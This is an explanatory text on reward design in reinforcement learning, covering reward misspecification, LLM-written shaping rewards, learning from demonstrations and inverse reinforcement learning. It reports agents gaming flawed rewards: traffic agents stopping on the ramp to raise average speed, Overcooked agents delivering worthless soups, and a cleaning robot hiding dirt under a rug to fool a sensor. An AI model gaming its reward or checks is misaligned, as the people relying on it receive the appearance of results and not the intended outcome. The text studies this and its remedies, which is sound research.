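A reward may also stop working when someone trains a more capable agent on it. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations (traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and paired each with a true reward. They trained agents on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones, mainly varying the size of the agents' neural networks. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward and less of the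 true one. This drop in true reward occurred in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it was sudden and came with a clear change in behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controls some of the cars joining a highway. The designer wants short journeys but rewards high average speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, so a designer who had tuned the reward with a small network would have seen nothing wrong. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. If ten cars on the highway slow from 30 to 25 metres per second to let one in, the average speed of all eleven is 25. If the eleventh car stops instead, the average is about 27, even though that car never finishes its journey.

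Four of the nine rewards had the right terms with the wrong weights, and only one of these caused a drop. The other five measured the wrong thing, or measured the right thing in only part of the simulation, and four of these caused a drop. This suggests that choosing the terms matters more than tuning the weights, but nine hand-picked examples are too few to be sure. Wrong weights can also do harm after longer training. In the Atari game, where the agent flies a plane, a reward that put too little weight on smooth movement gave good results at first, but the true reward later fell.

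Greater capability sometimes increased the true reward. Another reward function for the Atari game gave the agent credit for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they scored more points by passing checkpoints.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write rewards and revise them, which automates much of the trial and error. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 write shaping rewards for small grid worlds. In a task called DoorKey, for example, the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In one version the model wrote the reward in a single attempt. In another, it could revise the reward up to three times after short training runs. These are average success rates over ten runs:

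| Task | No shaping | Single attempt | With revisions | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 8 × 8 | 2% | 58% | 98% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 12% | 31% | 87% | 29% |
| LavaGap | 64% | 38% | 54% | 63% |
| FourRooms | 27% | 20% | 23% | 18% |

The single attempts were unreliable. Some rewards for DoorKey worked almost perfectly and others hardly at all. With one that gave 0.02 for every step forward, the agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. Other rewards used the wrong numbers to refer to the agent's actions. The last two rows of the table show that shaping can also make an agent worse, whoever writes the reward.

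To guide the revisions, a program checked for warning signs, such as a high shaped reward with few successes, and described them to the model. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the success rate and the average reward, success fell to 69% on DoorKey and 12% on KeyCorridor. When they added a general list of common mistakes but no diagnosis of the specific reward, success was 88% and 71%. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the list. In a further test, three different models received the same list and task description for both their single attempts and their revisions. None of the differences between single attempts and revisions was statistically reliable.

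In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026), Urgun and Gungor used a stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to repair the reward in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. Only a soup with three onions earned points, but the game's built-in shaping gave a reward of 5 for picking up any cooked soup. In 150 test episodes, agents trained on this shaping delivered 407 soups, none of which earned points, and 386 of them contained only one onion.

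The model received measurements of how much reward each candidate function gave for useful and useless actions. Its first repair penalised starting and picking up invalid soups. This stopped the worthless deliveries, but the agents then delivered nothing. They began to cooperate only when the model also gave both agents credit for putting ingredients in the pot. In this version of the game, one agent has to pass ingredients across a counter to the other, and the built-in shaping had rewarded only the agent that used them.

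The final reward led to an average score of about 68 on the runs used for this test when the agents shared credit. When the researchers instead gave all the credit for each ingredient to the agent that placed it, without changing the total, the score fell to 0.4. A designer working with several agents therefore has to decide who receives each reward as well as how large it is.

In the main comparison, the repaired reward led to an average score of 87 over five runs, compared with 66 for a hand-written reward, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true difference could be zero. The model without the special measurements scored 37.

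In both studies, the people who set up the task defined what counted as success. The language models were used to find better guidance towards that goal, and researchers could tell from the trained agents' scores whether the guidance had improved.

### A cleaning robot with a rug

When the only available measure of success is flawed, a better search for rewards will not reveal the flaw. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) gives a small example in which the flaw is known exactly. A robot moves around a 5-by-5 grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. Its reward depends on a cheap sensor's count of the squares that do not look dirty. The true objective is to put the dirt in the bin, but the robot can also cover the dirt with a rug.

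Osei first compared two hand-written policies in 20 random layouts. One always covered dirt and the other always took it to the bin. Their sensor scores were almost the same, 24.0 and 23.9, but the covering policy put no dirt in the bin, while the other delivered 3.6 patches on average. A robot trained on the sensor reward, with potential-based shaping to help it find the dirt, ended with a sensor score of 23 and delivered no dirt.

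The repair was a penalty of 2 for covering dirt, and for still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Since removing a patch from the sensor's view earns 1, covering it now loses 1 overall, while delivering it still gains 1. The penalised events account for the whole gap between the sensor and the goal:

patches removed from view = patches delivered + patches covered or left in the robot

This holds because every patch that disappears from view ends up in one of these places. The retrained robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four patches. It removed a third from view but never delivered it.

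Besides adding the penalty, Osei trained the second robot for longer and took half of each training batch from recordings of a policy that delivered dirt properly. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's performance fell back towards the original robot's. The penalty removed the incentive to fool the sensor, but the robot apparently still needed examples to learn the longer route of delivering dirt properly. The result also depends on Osei knowing every way to fool the sensor, which is possible on a 5-by-5 grid but much less likely for a household robot.

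### Why designers still use them

Dense rewards remain popular because agents often learn nothing without them. Without shaping, the agents in Overcooked scored zero, the arm never stacked a brick, and the DoorKey agent succeeded 2% of the time. A designer who removes the shaping terms therefore needs another way to guide the agent.

Hand-tuned sums, often with 20 or more terms, have also been the usual way to train walking robots, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025). Walking suits this approach because the designer wants the robot to move at a commanded speed, and its actual speed is easy to measure at every step, so the most important term can reward the goal directly. A bad gait is also usually easy to see, and when training takes only minutes, the designer can try many sets of weights in a day.

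That paper also shows how to avoid some of these problems by using fewer terms, which leaves fewer weights to tune and fewer interactions between terms. It adds a term only when the robot clearly needs it, relies mainly on the rewards for following the commanded speed, and aims to use nearly the same terms for different robots and algorithms.

Shaping also has theoretical support. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied agents that explore by seeking out unfamiliar situations. They proved that particular shaping rewards reduce the experience such an agent needs without hurting its eventual performance, and their experiments supported this. The result is stronger than policy invariance, which doesn't guarantee faster learning, but it applies only to suitable shaping rewards used in a specific way, not to an arbitrary sum of terms that a designer gives to a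 standard algorithm.

Some robotics researchers have found that they can drop many of the reward terms if they have good recordings. *OmniRetarget* (2025) trains humanoid robots to follow reference motions, including ones where they handle objects. Earlier projects added many terms, such as one for how long each foot touches the ground, to make up for errors in the reference motions. The paper calls tuning these terms "tedious and fragile". With cleaner motions, *OmniRetarget* needed only five terms. It took their weights unchanged from another project, and the trained policies worked on a real robot.

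Popov and colleagues also trained agents to stack bricks without their carefully designed shaping rewards. They started each attempt at a random point along a successful run by a previously trained agent, though a human demonstrator could also have supplied the starting points. The agent was then often close enough to the end to succeed by chance, so a reward for stacked bricks alone was enough. All of these agents learned the task within a million steps, compared with up to ten million for agents that started from the beginning and relied on the shaping terms.

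## Demonstrations as a replacement for shaping rewards

Popov and colleagues started each attempt partway along a successful run. This is easy in a simulator, but on a real table somebody would have to position the arm and bricks each time. Vecerik and colleagues used successful runs without needing special starting positions. After their agent got stuck on the outside of the socket under a distance reward, they switched to a sparse reward and added recordings of successful insertions to the agent's memory.

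### How DDPGfD learns from recordings

The method, DDPG from Demonstrations (DDPGfD), extends Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that trains two neural networks. The *critic* estimates the value of taking an action a in a state s, written Q(s, a). The *actor* is the policy, and training adjusts it to raise the critic's estimate. Both networks learn from a *replay buffer*, which stores past steps, each as a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

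DDPG can learn from steps that a different policy produced. A person's recording has the same format as the agent's own experience, so DDPGfD loads the recordings into the replay buffer before training and never deletes them.

The difficulty is that a recording of 25 steps has a reward only on the last one. The critic normally moves its estimate for a step towards a one-step target:

r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

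where s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the actor would choose there. At first, only the final step has a target above zero. Once its value has risen, an update can raise the value of the step before it, and so on back to the start. DDPGfD has three ways of speeding this up.

One is to replay some steps more often than others. Each step in the buffer has a priority:

p = δ² + λ|∇ₐQ|² + ε + ε_D

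Here δ is the critic's most recent error on that step, and the second term measures how strongly the step would change the actor. The small constant ε ensures that every step can be sampled, and ε_D is a bonus for demonstration steps only. The probability of sampling a step is proportional to p^0.3, so a step with a hundred times the priority is sampled about four times as often. The rewarded step has a large error at first, so it is sampled often. As its estimated value rises, the error moves to the step before it, which is then sampled more often. The priorities also determine how much of each training batch comes from demonstrations, so the ratio doesn't have to be set by hand.

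The critic also trains on an n-step target, which adds up the rewards of the next n recorded steps before relying on an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, π(sₙ))

If n is 5, a single update carries the reward at the end of a recording back five steps. But the n-step target depends on the demonstrator's later actions, which may be worse than the agent's own, so DDPGfD trains on both one-step and n-step targets.

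Finally, DDPGfD makes 40 learning updates for every step the robot takes, because robot time is scarcer than computing time. Too many updates on old data can give the critic wrong values for states the agent has not visited. Vecerik and colleagues saw no loss of efficiency per update up to 20 updates per step, and chose 40 as a compromise.

This method uses the demonstrations only to help the critic learn where the reward is and which states lead to it. It does not reward the agent for resembling the demonstrator.

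### Four insertion tasks and a real clip

Vecerik and colleagues tested DDPGfD in simulation with a rigid peg, a hard drive that had to enter a computer case the right way round, a flexible two-pronged clip, and a cable modelled as a chain of 20 links. They recorded 100 demonstrations per task, which took 10 to 15 minutes of robot time. The sparse reward was 10 for success, and success ended the episode.

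The researchers trained DDPGfD and ordinary DDPG on a sparse reward and on a carefully tuned two-phase shaped reward, with 64 trials. Both agents used prioritized replay and n-step targets, so the main difference was that DDPGfD had demonstrations. DDPGfD learned nearly as well from the sparse reward as from the shaped one. It beat ordinary DDPG on every task, even when DDPG had the shaped reward, and its results varied less between trials. The researchers scored all agents on the shaped reward, which if anything favours the agents that trained on it.

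Plain imitation did poorly on all four tasks. DDPGfD usually needed only a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator, because discounting made finishing sooner worth more. It also beat DDPG on the hard-drive task, where the demonstrations were relatively poor.

For the clip task, the researchers varied the number of demonstrations from 1 to 100. One was enough to learn the task, which surprised them because a demonstration contains only one rewarded step. Going from 50 to 100 brought little further improvement.

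In two runs on a real arm learning to insert a nylon clip, DDPGfD with the sparse reward learned faster than DDPG with the shaped reward. Two runs are few, but the result agrees with the simulations.

The shaped reward did better in these experiments than the paper's abstract suggests. Ordinary DDPG could also solve the simulated tasks with the tuned reward and no demonstrations, so the demonstrations saved the designers that tuning and made learning faster.

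The designers also still had to write the success condition, which was a threshold on a weighted distance. On the real robot, a program calculated the prongs' position from the arm's joint angles, so a flexible prong that had bent aside might count as inserted. Demonstrations in the replay buffer can't correct this kind of mistake.

### A hand with 24 joints

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, studied harder movements with a simulated five-fingered hand. The hand had to carry a ball to a target, turn a pen to a given angle, open a latched door and hammer in a nail. With a sparse reward and random exploration, agents succeeded only at turning the pen.

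The method starts with imitation. The imitating policies usually failed, and in the hammering task they often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The demonstrations show how to hit the nail, but an agent can't make much use of that part until it can hold the hammer. The method therefore keeps an imitation term in the learning rule during reinforcement learning and multiplies the term's weight by 0.95 after each round of training. After 50 rounds, the weight has fallen to about 8% of its starting value, and the agent is learning almost entirely from the sparse reward.

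The table gives the hours of simulated robot time that agents needed to reach a 90% success rate:

| Task | 25 demonstrations, sparse reward | Shaped reward only | Sparse reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 5.8 | 98 | never |
| Hammer | 6.1 | 50 | never |
| Door | 4.7 | 16 | never |
| Pen | 3.3 | 96 | 322 |

The gain was largest for the pen, but its demonstrations came from an agent that had trained for a long time on a shaped reward. The researchers recorded an agent because people found the pen hard to handle in virtual reality without a sense of touch. The 3.3 hours don't include the agent's training, and somebody still had to design its shaped reward.

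Agents trained on shaped rewards also gripped the hammer in odd ways and used the wrist awkwardly to unlatch the door, while agents trained with demonstrations moved more like people. Rajeswaran and colleagues judged this from videos and admit that it is hard to measure.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested robustness by training with a single ball and then changing its size and mass. The policy that had learned from demonstrations handled many more variants than the one trained with a shaped reward. When they trained on a range of balls, agents with the shaped reward failed to learn in a comparable time, while those with demonstrations succeeded and became even more robust. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggest that human strategies are already robust and that a shaped reward fails to capture this. The comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the two groups differed in their rewards as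 well as their demonstrations. Training agents with both demonstrations and a shaped reward would have helped separate the two effects.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corrective Demonstrations and a Low-Cost Sensor* (2022) reports a limit to this robustness in a pilot study with the same method and recordings. The policy succeeded more than 95% of the time within the 30 cm wide area where it had trained, but only 69% of the time across a 50 cm wide area.

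DDPGfD learned far more slowly than this method on all four tasks. The demonstrations may not be the cause, since ordinary DDPG couldn't learn the tasks from shaped rewards either, even after considerable tuning.

### Corrections and a success detector

More recent systems train directly on real robots and require more human input than a set of recorded demonstrations. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025) describes one such system, HIL-SERL.

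The designer doesn't write a success condition for it. Instead, a person steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes, and a neural network learns to tell them apart from camera images. The robot earns a reward only when this detector reports success. (In tasks that involve grasping, there is also a small penalty for using the gripper, to discourage needless opening and closing.)

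The person then records 20 to 30 demonstrations. Half of each training batch comes from these and half from the robot's own experience. During training, the person watches and takes over with a handheld controller whenever the robot gets stuck or heads toward failure. These corrections join the demonstrations, and the person gives fewer of them as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues warn against long takeovers that finish the task, because they make the critic's estimates too high. Presumably the critic then assigns high values to states from which only the person would have succeeded.

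These are some of the results, from 100 test attempts per task:

| Task | Training time | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Fitting a dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 hours | 8% | 100% |

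For the first four tasks, the imitation policies had the same number of demonstrations and a comparable number of corrections, so the gain comes from how the learner used them. HIL-SERL was also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for the imitation policies.

Luo and colleagues removed the human help in stages on three tasks. Without demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it succeeded 48% of the time at the memory card task, never at the dashboard panel task, and always at flipping an object in a pan. The Jenga robot also learned from demonstrations alone, because a person can't usefully correct a whip in mid-swing. Corrections seem to matter most in slow, precise tasks, where the robot can go wrong in many ways that the demonstrations don't show.

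*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) supports this explanation with a more direct comparison, although its robots learned by imitation only. On two tasks with small blocks, the researchers added either more clean demonstrations or the same amount of data showing an operator recovering from the robot's failures. The recovery data raised the average success rate by 7 percentage points more than the clean demonstrations did.

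Other results suggest that corrections are not always necessary. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), replaying recorded demonstrations and having a person guide the exploration each led to 100% success on four real tasks, though with only ten test episodes per task. Learning was faster with the replayed demonstrations. The recordings don't have to be complete, either. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) reports average success rates of 83% to 100%, including for agents whose demonstrations never reached the goal. Such recordings contain no reward for success, but they bring the agent close enough to the goal to find that reward.

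A success detector saves the designer from writing a reward formula, but it can be wrong. Luo and colleagues report more than 95% accuracy on test images, and a robot may find the remaining errors during training. Similarly, Schoettler and colleagues' arm lowered a plug in front of the socket because the camera image looked right. Luo and colleagues collect more examples of whatever the detector gets wrong, but someone has to notice the errors first.

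### One recording instead of a supervisor

Watching a robot for hours is tiring, so *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human supervisor with AutoSERL, a system of rules based on a single recorded demonstration. AutoSERL compares the arm's position with a section of the recorded path that moves forward over time. If the arm strays more than 2 cm from that section, the system steers it back to the nearest point, provided that point lies ahead. If the arm makes no progress near the object for 20 steps, the system moves it to a safe position and replays part of the recording. Once the robot completes an episode with fewer than ten of these interventions, the system stops intervening permanently.

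Liu and colleagues measured how long each system had to train before it succeeded in all 50 test attempts:

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
| Inserting a plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

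HIL-SERL had 20 demonstrations and a person giving corrections. An older system with 20 demonstrations and no corrections, trained for as long as AutoSERL, succeeded in 20 of 50 attempts with the USB plug, 6 with the correction tape and none in the other four tasks.

The guidance has to end at the right time. When Liu and colleagues left it on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked and then got worse because the robot came to rely on the guidance. In another test, they kept the steering but removed the replay, and the arm learned less well than with no guidance at all because the steering could bring it into positions where it got stuck. A robot that eventually learns on its own can also improve on a clumsy recording. In one case, the robot learned to insert a plug in 54 steps from a recording that took 99.

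AutoSERL needed only one recorded demonstration, but a person still labelled each success by hand, chose two recovery points on the path, and set several thresholds, which worked best at moderate values. In the tests above, the objects always started in the same place. When Liu and colleagues moved the plug's starting position by up to 3 cm, AutoSERL still learned more reliably than the older system.

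Demonstrations plus corrections are still widely used. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations and then uses a person's corrections, and *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes several projects that use human corrections to fine-tune large pretrained robot models.

### Turning a recording into a potential

A demonstration can also supply the shaping reward. A recorded path shows a way around the wall, so progress along it is a better guide than straight-line distance. If the designer uses that progress as a potential function, the shaping reward doesn't change the best policy.

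Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, start by giving each state in a recording the value it would have if the agent followed the recording from there. With a reward of 1 for success, the value of the recorded state at step t is

V(sₜ) = γᴴ⁻ᵗ

where H is the number of the last step before the goal.

In the socket example, the recorded route from the wall to the bottom takes 12 moves. With γ at 0.9, the plug's value is 0.9¹¹, or 0.314, at the wall and 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, after the first move. If these values were the whole potential, lifting the plug would give a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.349 − 0.314 = 0, and staying at the wall would give 0.9 × 0.314 − 0.314 = −0.031, so lifting would earn more than staying. With straight-line distance as the potential, staying earned 0.2 and lifting lost 0.01, which kept the plug at the wall.

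An agent is rarely in exactly a recorded state, so the full potential includes a second term:

Φ(s) = max over recorded states sₜ of [γᴴ⁻ᵗ + Ṽ(s, sₜ)]

Here Ṽ(s, sₜ) is a learned estimate of how easily the agent can get from s to sₜ. It is 1 when the agent is already at sₜ and falls as the number of steps grows. The maximum covers only recorded states within the range where the estimate is reliable, and if there are several recordings, the agent uses the one that gives the highest potential. Suppose the agent could join the path in three steps at a point with a value of 0.43 and a Ṽ of 0.81, or in five steps at a later point where both are 0.66. The sums are 1.24 and 1.32, so the maximum is at the later point. The agent then trains on the sparse reward plus the usual potential-based term.

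The agent learns Ṽ beforehand from general practice. In the experiments, a simulated arm first practised pushing a puck up to 10 cm across an open table. It then had to push the puck into a slot with walls on three sides, using one recording of the puck's movement and a sparse reward. Ten agents that only had the recording in their replay buffer succeeded 30% of the time on average, and at least half never succeeded. The average was 88% with the potential alone and 99% with both. The best agents took about 30 steps, compared with 100 in the recording.

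The comparison somewhat favours the potential, because only the agents that used it benefited from the earlier practice at pushing. When the puck could start in either of two areas, the potential alone led to 95% success, but adding the recordings to the buffer reduced the average to 77%, apparently because a few agents failed completely.

Koprulu and colleagues also experimented with the agent's discount factor. They started it at zero, so that the agent maximised only its next shaped reward, and gradually raised it to the value in the shaping formula. This temporarily breaks the rule that the two discount factors must match. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained an agent to maximise only its immediate reward throughout. The agent moved blocks according to written instructions,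 sometimes around other blocks. Shaping based on demonstrations made this approach workable, and its errors were 24% smaller than those of ordinary supervised learning.

### Following a motion moment by moment

Humanoid robots often learn from a more literal use of recordings. A *motion-tracking reward* compares the robot at each moment with the same moment in a recorded movement. A typical term is

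r = exp(−e²/σ²)

where e is the error, such as the distance between the robot's hand and its place in the recording, and σ sets how quickly the reward falls. With σ at 30 cm, an error of 10 cm earns 0.89 and an error of 30 cm earns 0.37. Designers add up terms of this kind for the joints, the body and their speeds, usually with a few penalties to protect the motors. The five-term reward in *OmniRetarget* belongs to this family.

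The robot gets useful feedback at every step and never has to discover the movement by chance. But a tracking reward is not a difference of potentials. The robot earns this reward for as long as it matches the recording, so the best policy is to follow the recording even where the recording is wrong. This is fine for a dance, where the task is to follow the movement. But a robot that has to insert a plug would have no reason to skip the demonstrator's hesitation above the socket.

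### When the demonstration is poor

Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, argue that many methods quietly assume perfect demonstrations. Some penalise the policy for departing from the demonstrated actions:

maximise return − β × Σ(policy's action − demonstrated action)²

If a demonstrated action is bad, this penalty keeps pulling the agent towards it. Reducing β to zero during training, much as Rajeswaran and colleagues do with their imitation term, solves the problem, but the designer has to choose how fast to reduce it.

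They make the same objection to keeping recordings in the replay buffer permanently, as DDPGfD does. The objection seems weaker there, because a recorded step accurately shows what an action led to, even if the action was a poor choice, and because DDPGfD's agents ended up faster than their demonstrators. The n-step targets carry some of the demonstrator's later mistakes into the critic's estimates, but the one-step targets work against this.

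In *D-Shape*, Wang, Warnell and Stone (2023) compared a tracking reward with potential-based shaping when the demonstration was wrong. An agent had to cross an empty grid to the opposite corner, losing 1 point per step. The demonstration was a single recording of positions, which in some tests ended up to 6 squares from the goal in the smaller grids and up to 12 in the largest. The D-Shape agent received the next recorded position as a target, and its potential was the negative distance to that target. It also used hindsight relabelling.

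D-Shape learned the best route with every recording. It also learned faster than its rivals, partly because of the relabelling. A simpler agent received the negative of the distance, multiplied by a weight, as an ordinary reward. It also learned the best route when the weight was well chosen, but more slowly. In a further test of three weights, its performance moved away from the best possible at the largest weight, 25.

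A rough calculation without discounting suggests why. Suppose the recording ends 6 squares short of the real goal and its last position remains the target. Walking on to the goal then loses 25 × (1 + 2 + … + 6) = 525 points of tracking reward, while standing still for the rest of a 500-step episode loses less than 500. At a weight of 20, walking on loses only 420 points plus the penalty for the 6 steps, so it is worthwhile in a small grid. With the potential, these losses cancel over the episode, and no weight can make the wrong square the best place to stop.

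### A recording from a different hole

A demonstration can be good but come from a slightly different task. In Guo, Gao and colleagues' *Reinforcement learning with Demonstrations from Mismatched Task under Sparse Reward* (2022), a simulated arm had 40 recordings of inserting a peg into a hole shaped like the digit 0. It then had to learn insertion for holes shaped like 1, 2, 3 and 4, with a reward of 1 for full insertion and 0 otherwise.

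Recordings in a replay buffer can stop being useful in this situation. An agent that follows them reaches the new hole but fails to insert the peg, so it receives no reward. After enough failures, the critic gives the whole recorded route a low value, and the agent starts searching elsewhere, even though most of the route was right.

Guo and colleagues keep the route attractive by turning it into a potential. They estimate the value of each recorded state using a discount factor γ₀, and train the estimate towards zero for states far from the recordings. In the new task, they use a larger discount factor, γ₁, for both the agent and the shaping. On the recorded route, each value is γ₀ times the next one, so a step along it earns

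γ₁V(s′) − V(s) = (γ₁ − γ₀)V(s′)

With γ₀ at 0.9, γ₁ at 0.95 and a next value of 0.5, that is 0.025. This is small but positive, so an agent whose estimates start at zero has an immediate reason to follow the route. Because this is still potential-based shaping, the agent can leave the route near the hole if a different movement works better there.

In simulation, this method had the highest success rate on all four new shapes. When the task was almost the same as the recorded one, it did about as well as the method that keeps the recordings in the buffer. Its advantage grew as the hole's shape changed and the hole's position varied by larger random amounts. On a real arm, policies trained in simulation succeeded in 92% to 100% of attempts, with 25 attempts per shape.

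Guo and colleagues' recordings came from an agent trained on a carefully designed dense reward, so here too the shaping happened at an earlier stage, although a person could have made the recordings instead. The benefit also fades as the new task becomes less like the old one. The method still depends on the sparse reward for the new hole, because an agent with only the recordings could not learn that the hole had changed.

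## Demonstrations as evidence of what the reward should be

Guo and colleagues' recordings guided the search but could not replace the written reward. If a designer doesn't trust the written reward but someone can already perform the task, a program can try to infer the reward from their demonstrations.

### From behaviour back to a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which reward functions would make an expert's policy the best. A reward qualifies if, in every state, the expert's action has at least as high a value as any other action. Many rewards qualify, even one that is zero everywhere, so they prefer a reward under which the expert's actions beat the alternatives by a wide margin. They also penalise the total size of the rewards, which favours rewards in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. For the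 plug, the ideal solution would be a single reward at the bottom of the socket.

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning*, were interested in tasks such as driving, where people know what matters but not how to trade one thing off against another. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer can list, with unknown weights:

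R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The return is then the same weighted sum of the features' totals over the episode. If a learner's totals match the expert's, their returns match too, whatever the weights are. Suppose an expert's trips average 20 minutes and two hard stops. A learner with the same averages does exactly as well as the expert, whether a hard stop is as bad as one extra minute or ten.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm looks for such a policy by repeatedly trying weights, training on them and comparing the resulting totals with the expert's. They proved that it finishes in a small number of rounds and that its policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward. The designer no longer has to choose weights by trial and error, but still has to list the right features. A learner that matches the expert's totals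 also reproduces the expert's mistakes.

### A model of an imperfect expert

Real experts are inconsistent. A driver who knows the fastest route will sometimes miss a turn, and under Ng and Russell's condition a single poor action is enough to rule out the true reward. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave every possible trajectory (a complete sequence of states and actions) a probability that grows with its return. A common way of writing the model is

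P(trajectory) = exp(β × return) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(β × return) over all possible trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how reliably the expert picks trajectories with high returns. If β is 1, a trajectory whose return is higher by 1 is about 2.7 times as likely. If β is 0, the expert acts at random and the demonstrations contain no information about the reward.

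The method is called "maximum entropy" because its formula gives the probability distribution with the highest entropy among the many that match the expert's average feature totals. This distribution assumes as little as possible beyond those totals.

To learn a reward, the program searches for the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable. Each update raises the weight of features that the expert accumulates more of than the model predicts, and lowers the weight of those the expert accumulates less of. The updates stop when the expert's totals match the model's, which is also Abbeel and Ng's goal.

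In *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), Ziebart and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers. They used it to predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination when the driver was partway there.

### One detour and two candidate rewards

Suppose a person guides the arm along the twelve-step detour around the socket wall. The designer has two explanations in mind. Either the person wants the plug to be as close to the bottom as possible at every step, or the person wants it inserted, which would be worth 10 on the twelfth step and nothing before that. To keep the sum short, suppose also that the only alternative to the detour is to wait at the wall forever. With γ at 0.9 and β at 1, the two rewards make very different predictions:

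| Candidate reward | Return for waiting | Return for the detour | Probability of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the distance at each step | −20 | −24.5 | 0.011 |
| 10 for insertion | 0 | 3.1 | 0.96 |

For the distance reward, the probability is e^(−24.5) / (e^(−24.5) + e^(−20)), or 1/(1 + e^4.5). If the designer considered the two rewards equally likely beforehand, then by Bayes' rule the odds after one demonstration are 0.96 to 0.011, or about 87 to 1 in favour of the insertion reward. One recording is therefore strong evidence that closeness was not what the person wanted.

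Most of that evidence comes from the detour's low probability under the distance reward. If insertion were worth 1 instead of 10, the detour would have a probability of only 0.58 under the insertion reward, but the odds would still favor that reward by about 52 to 1. A second, independent detour would raise the original odds to about 7,500 to 1.

The result depends heavily on β and also on where the plug starts. With β at 0.1, the odds after one demonstration are only 1.5 to 1, because such an erratic person could easily have taken the detour by chance. If the plug starts in the opening, the person would almost certainly push it straight in under either reward, so the demonstration hardly changes the odds.

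Learning a reward from scratch is harder than choosing between two candidates. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an agent has to reach the centre of a flat area from any starting point. A maximum-entropy method learned a reward from four recorded paths, but the reward was high only near those paths, so it gave little guidance to an agent that started elsewhere.

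Their own method trains a policy on the current reward, measures how much the policy's actions differ from the expert's, and adjusts the reward to shrink the difference. The policy explores while it trains, so the reward also has to be useful in situations the recordings don't cover. On two simulated robot tasks, the method's success rate was more than double that of earlier methods in the hardest tests with new situations.

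### Treating the written reward as evidence

People also write rewards with a goal in mind, so Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about the *true reward*, a function that would express the intended objective exactly. They assume that designers picture or test a few settings and are likely to choose a reward that leads to good behaviour there. The written reward is good evidence about what the designer wants in those settings, but not necessarily in others.

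As in Abbeel and Ng's work, every reward is a weighted sum of features. If a candidate for the true reward has weights w, its probability given the written reward is

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z̃(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before we see the written reward. φ̃ is the vector of average feature totals for a robot that follows the written reward in the designer's own setting, so w·φ̃ is the return this behaviour would earn under the candidate. β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Z̃(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable by giving a high return to all behaviour alike.

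In their example, a robot has to reach a target across a grid of dirt and grass. The designer wants it to arrive quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward for that. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, so the designer doesn't think about lava, which covers 5% of the test map.

The robot never encounters lava in training, whatever reward the designer writes, so the weight on lava is always multiplied by zero. The written reward therefore provides evidence about the grass, but it leaves a candidate reward with a large penalty for lava exactly as likely as one that ignores lava.

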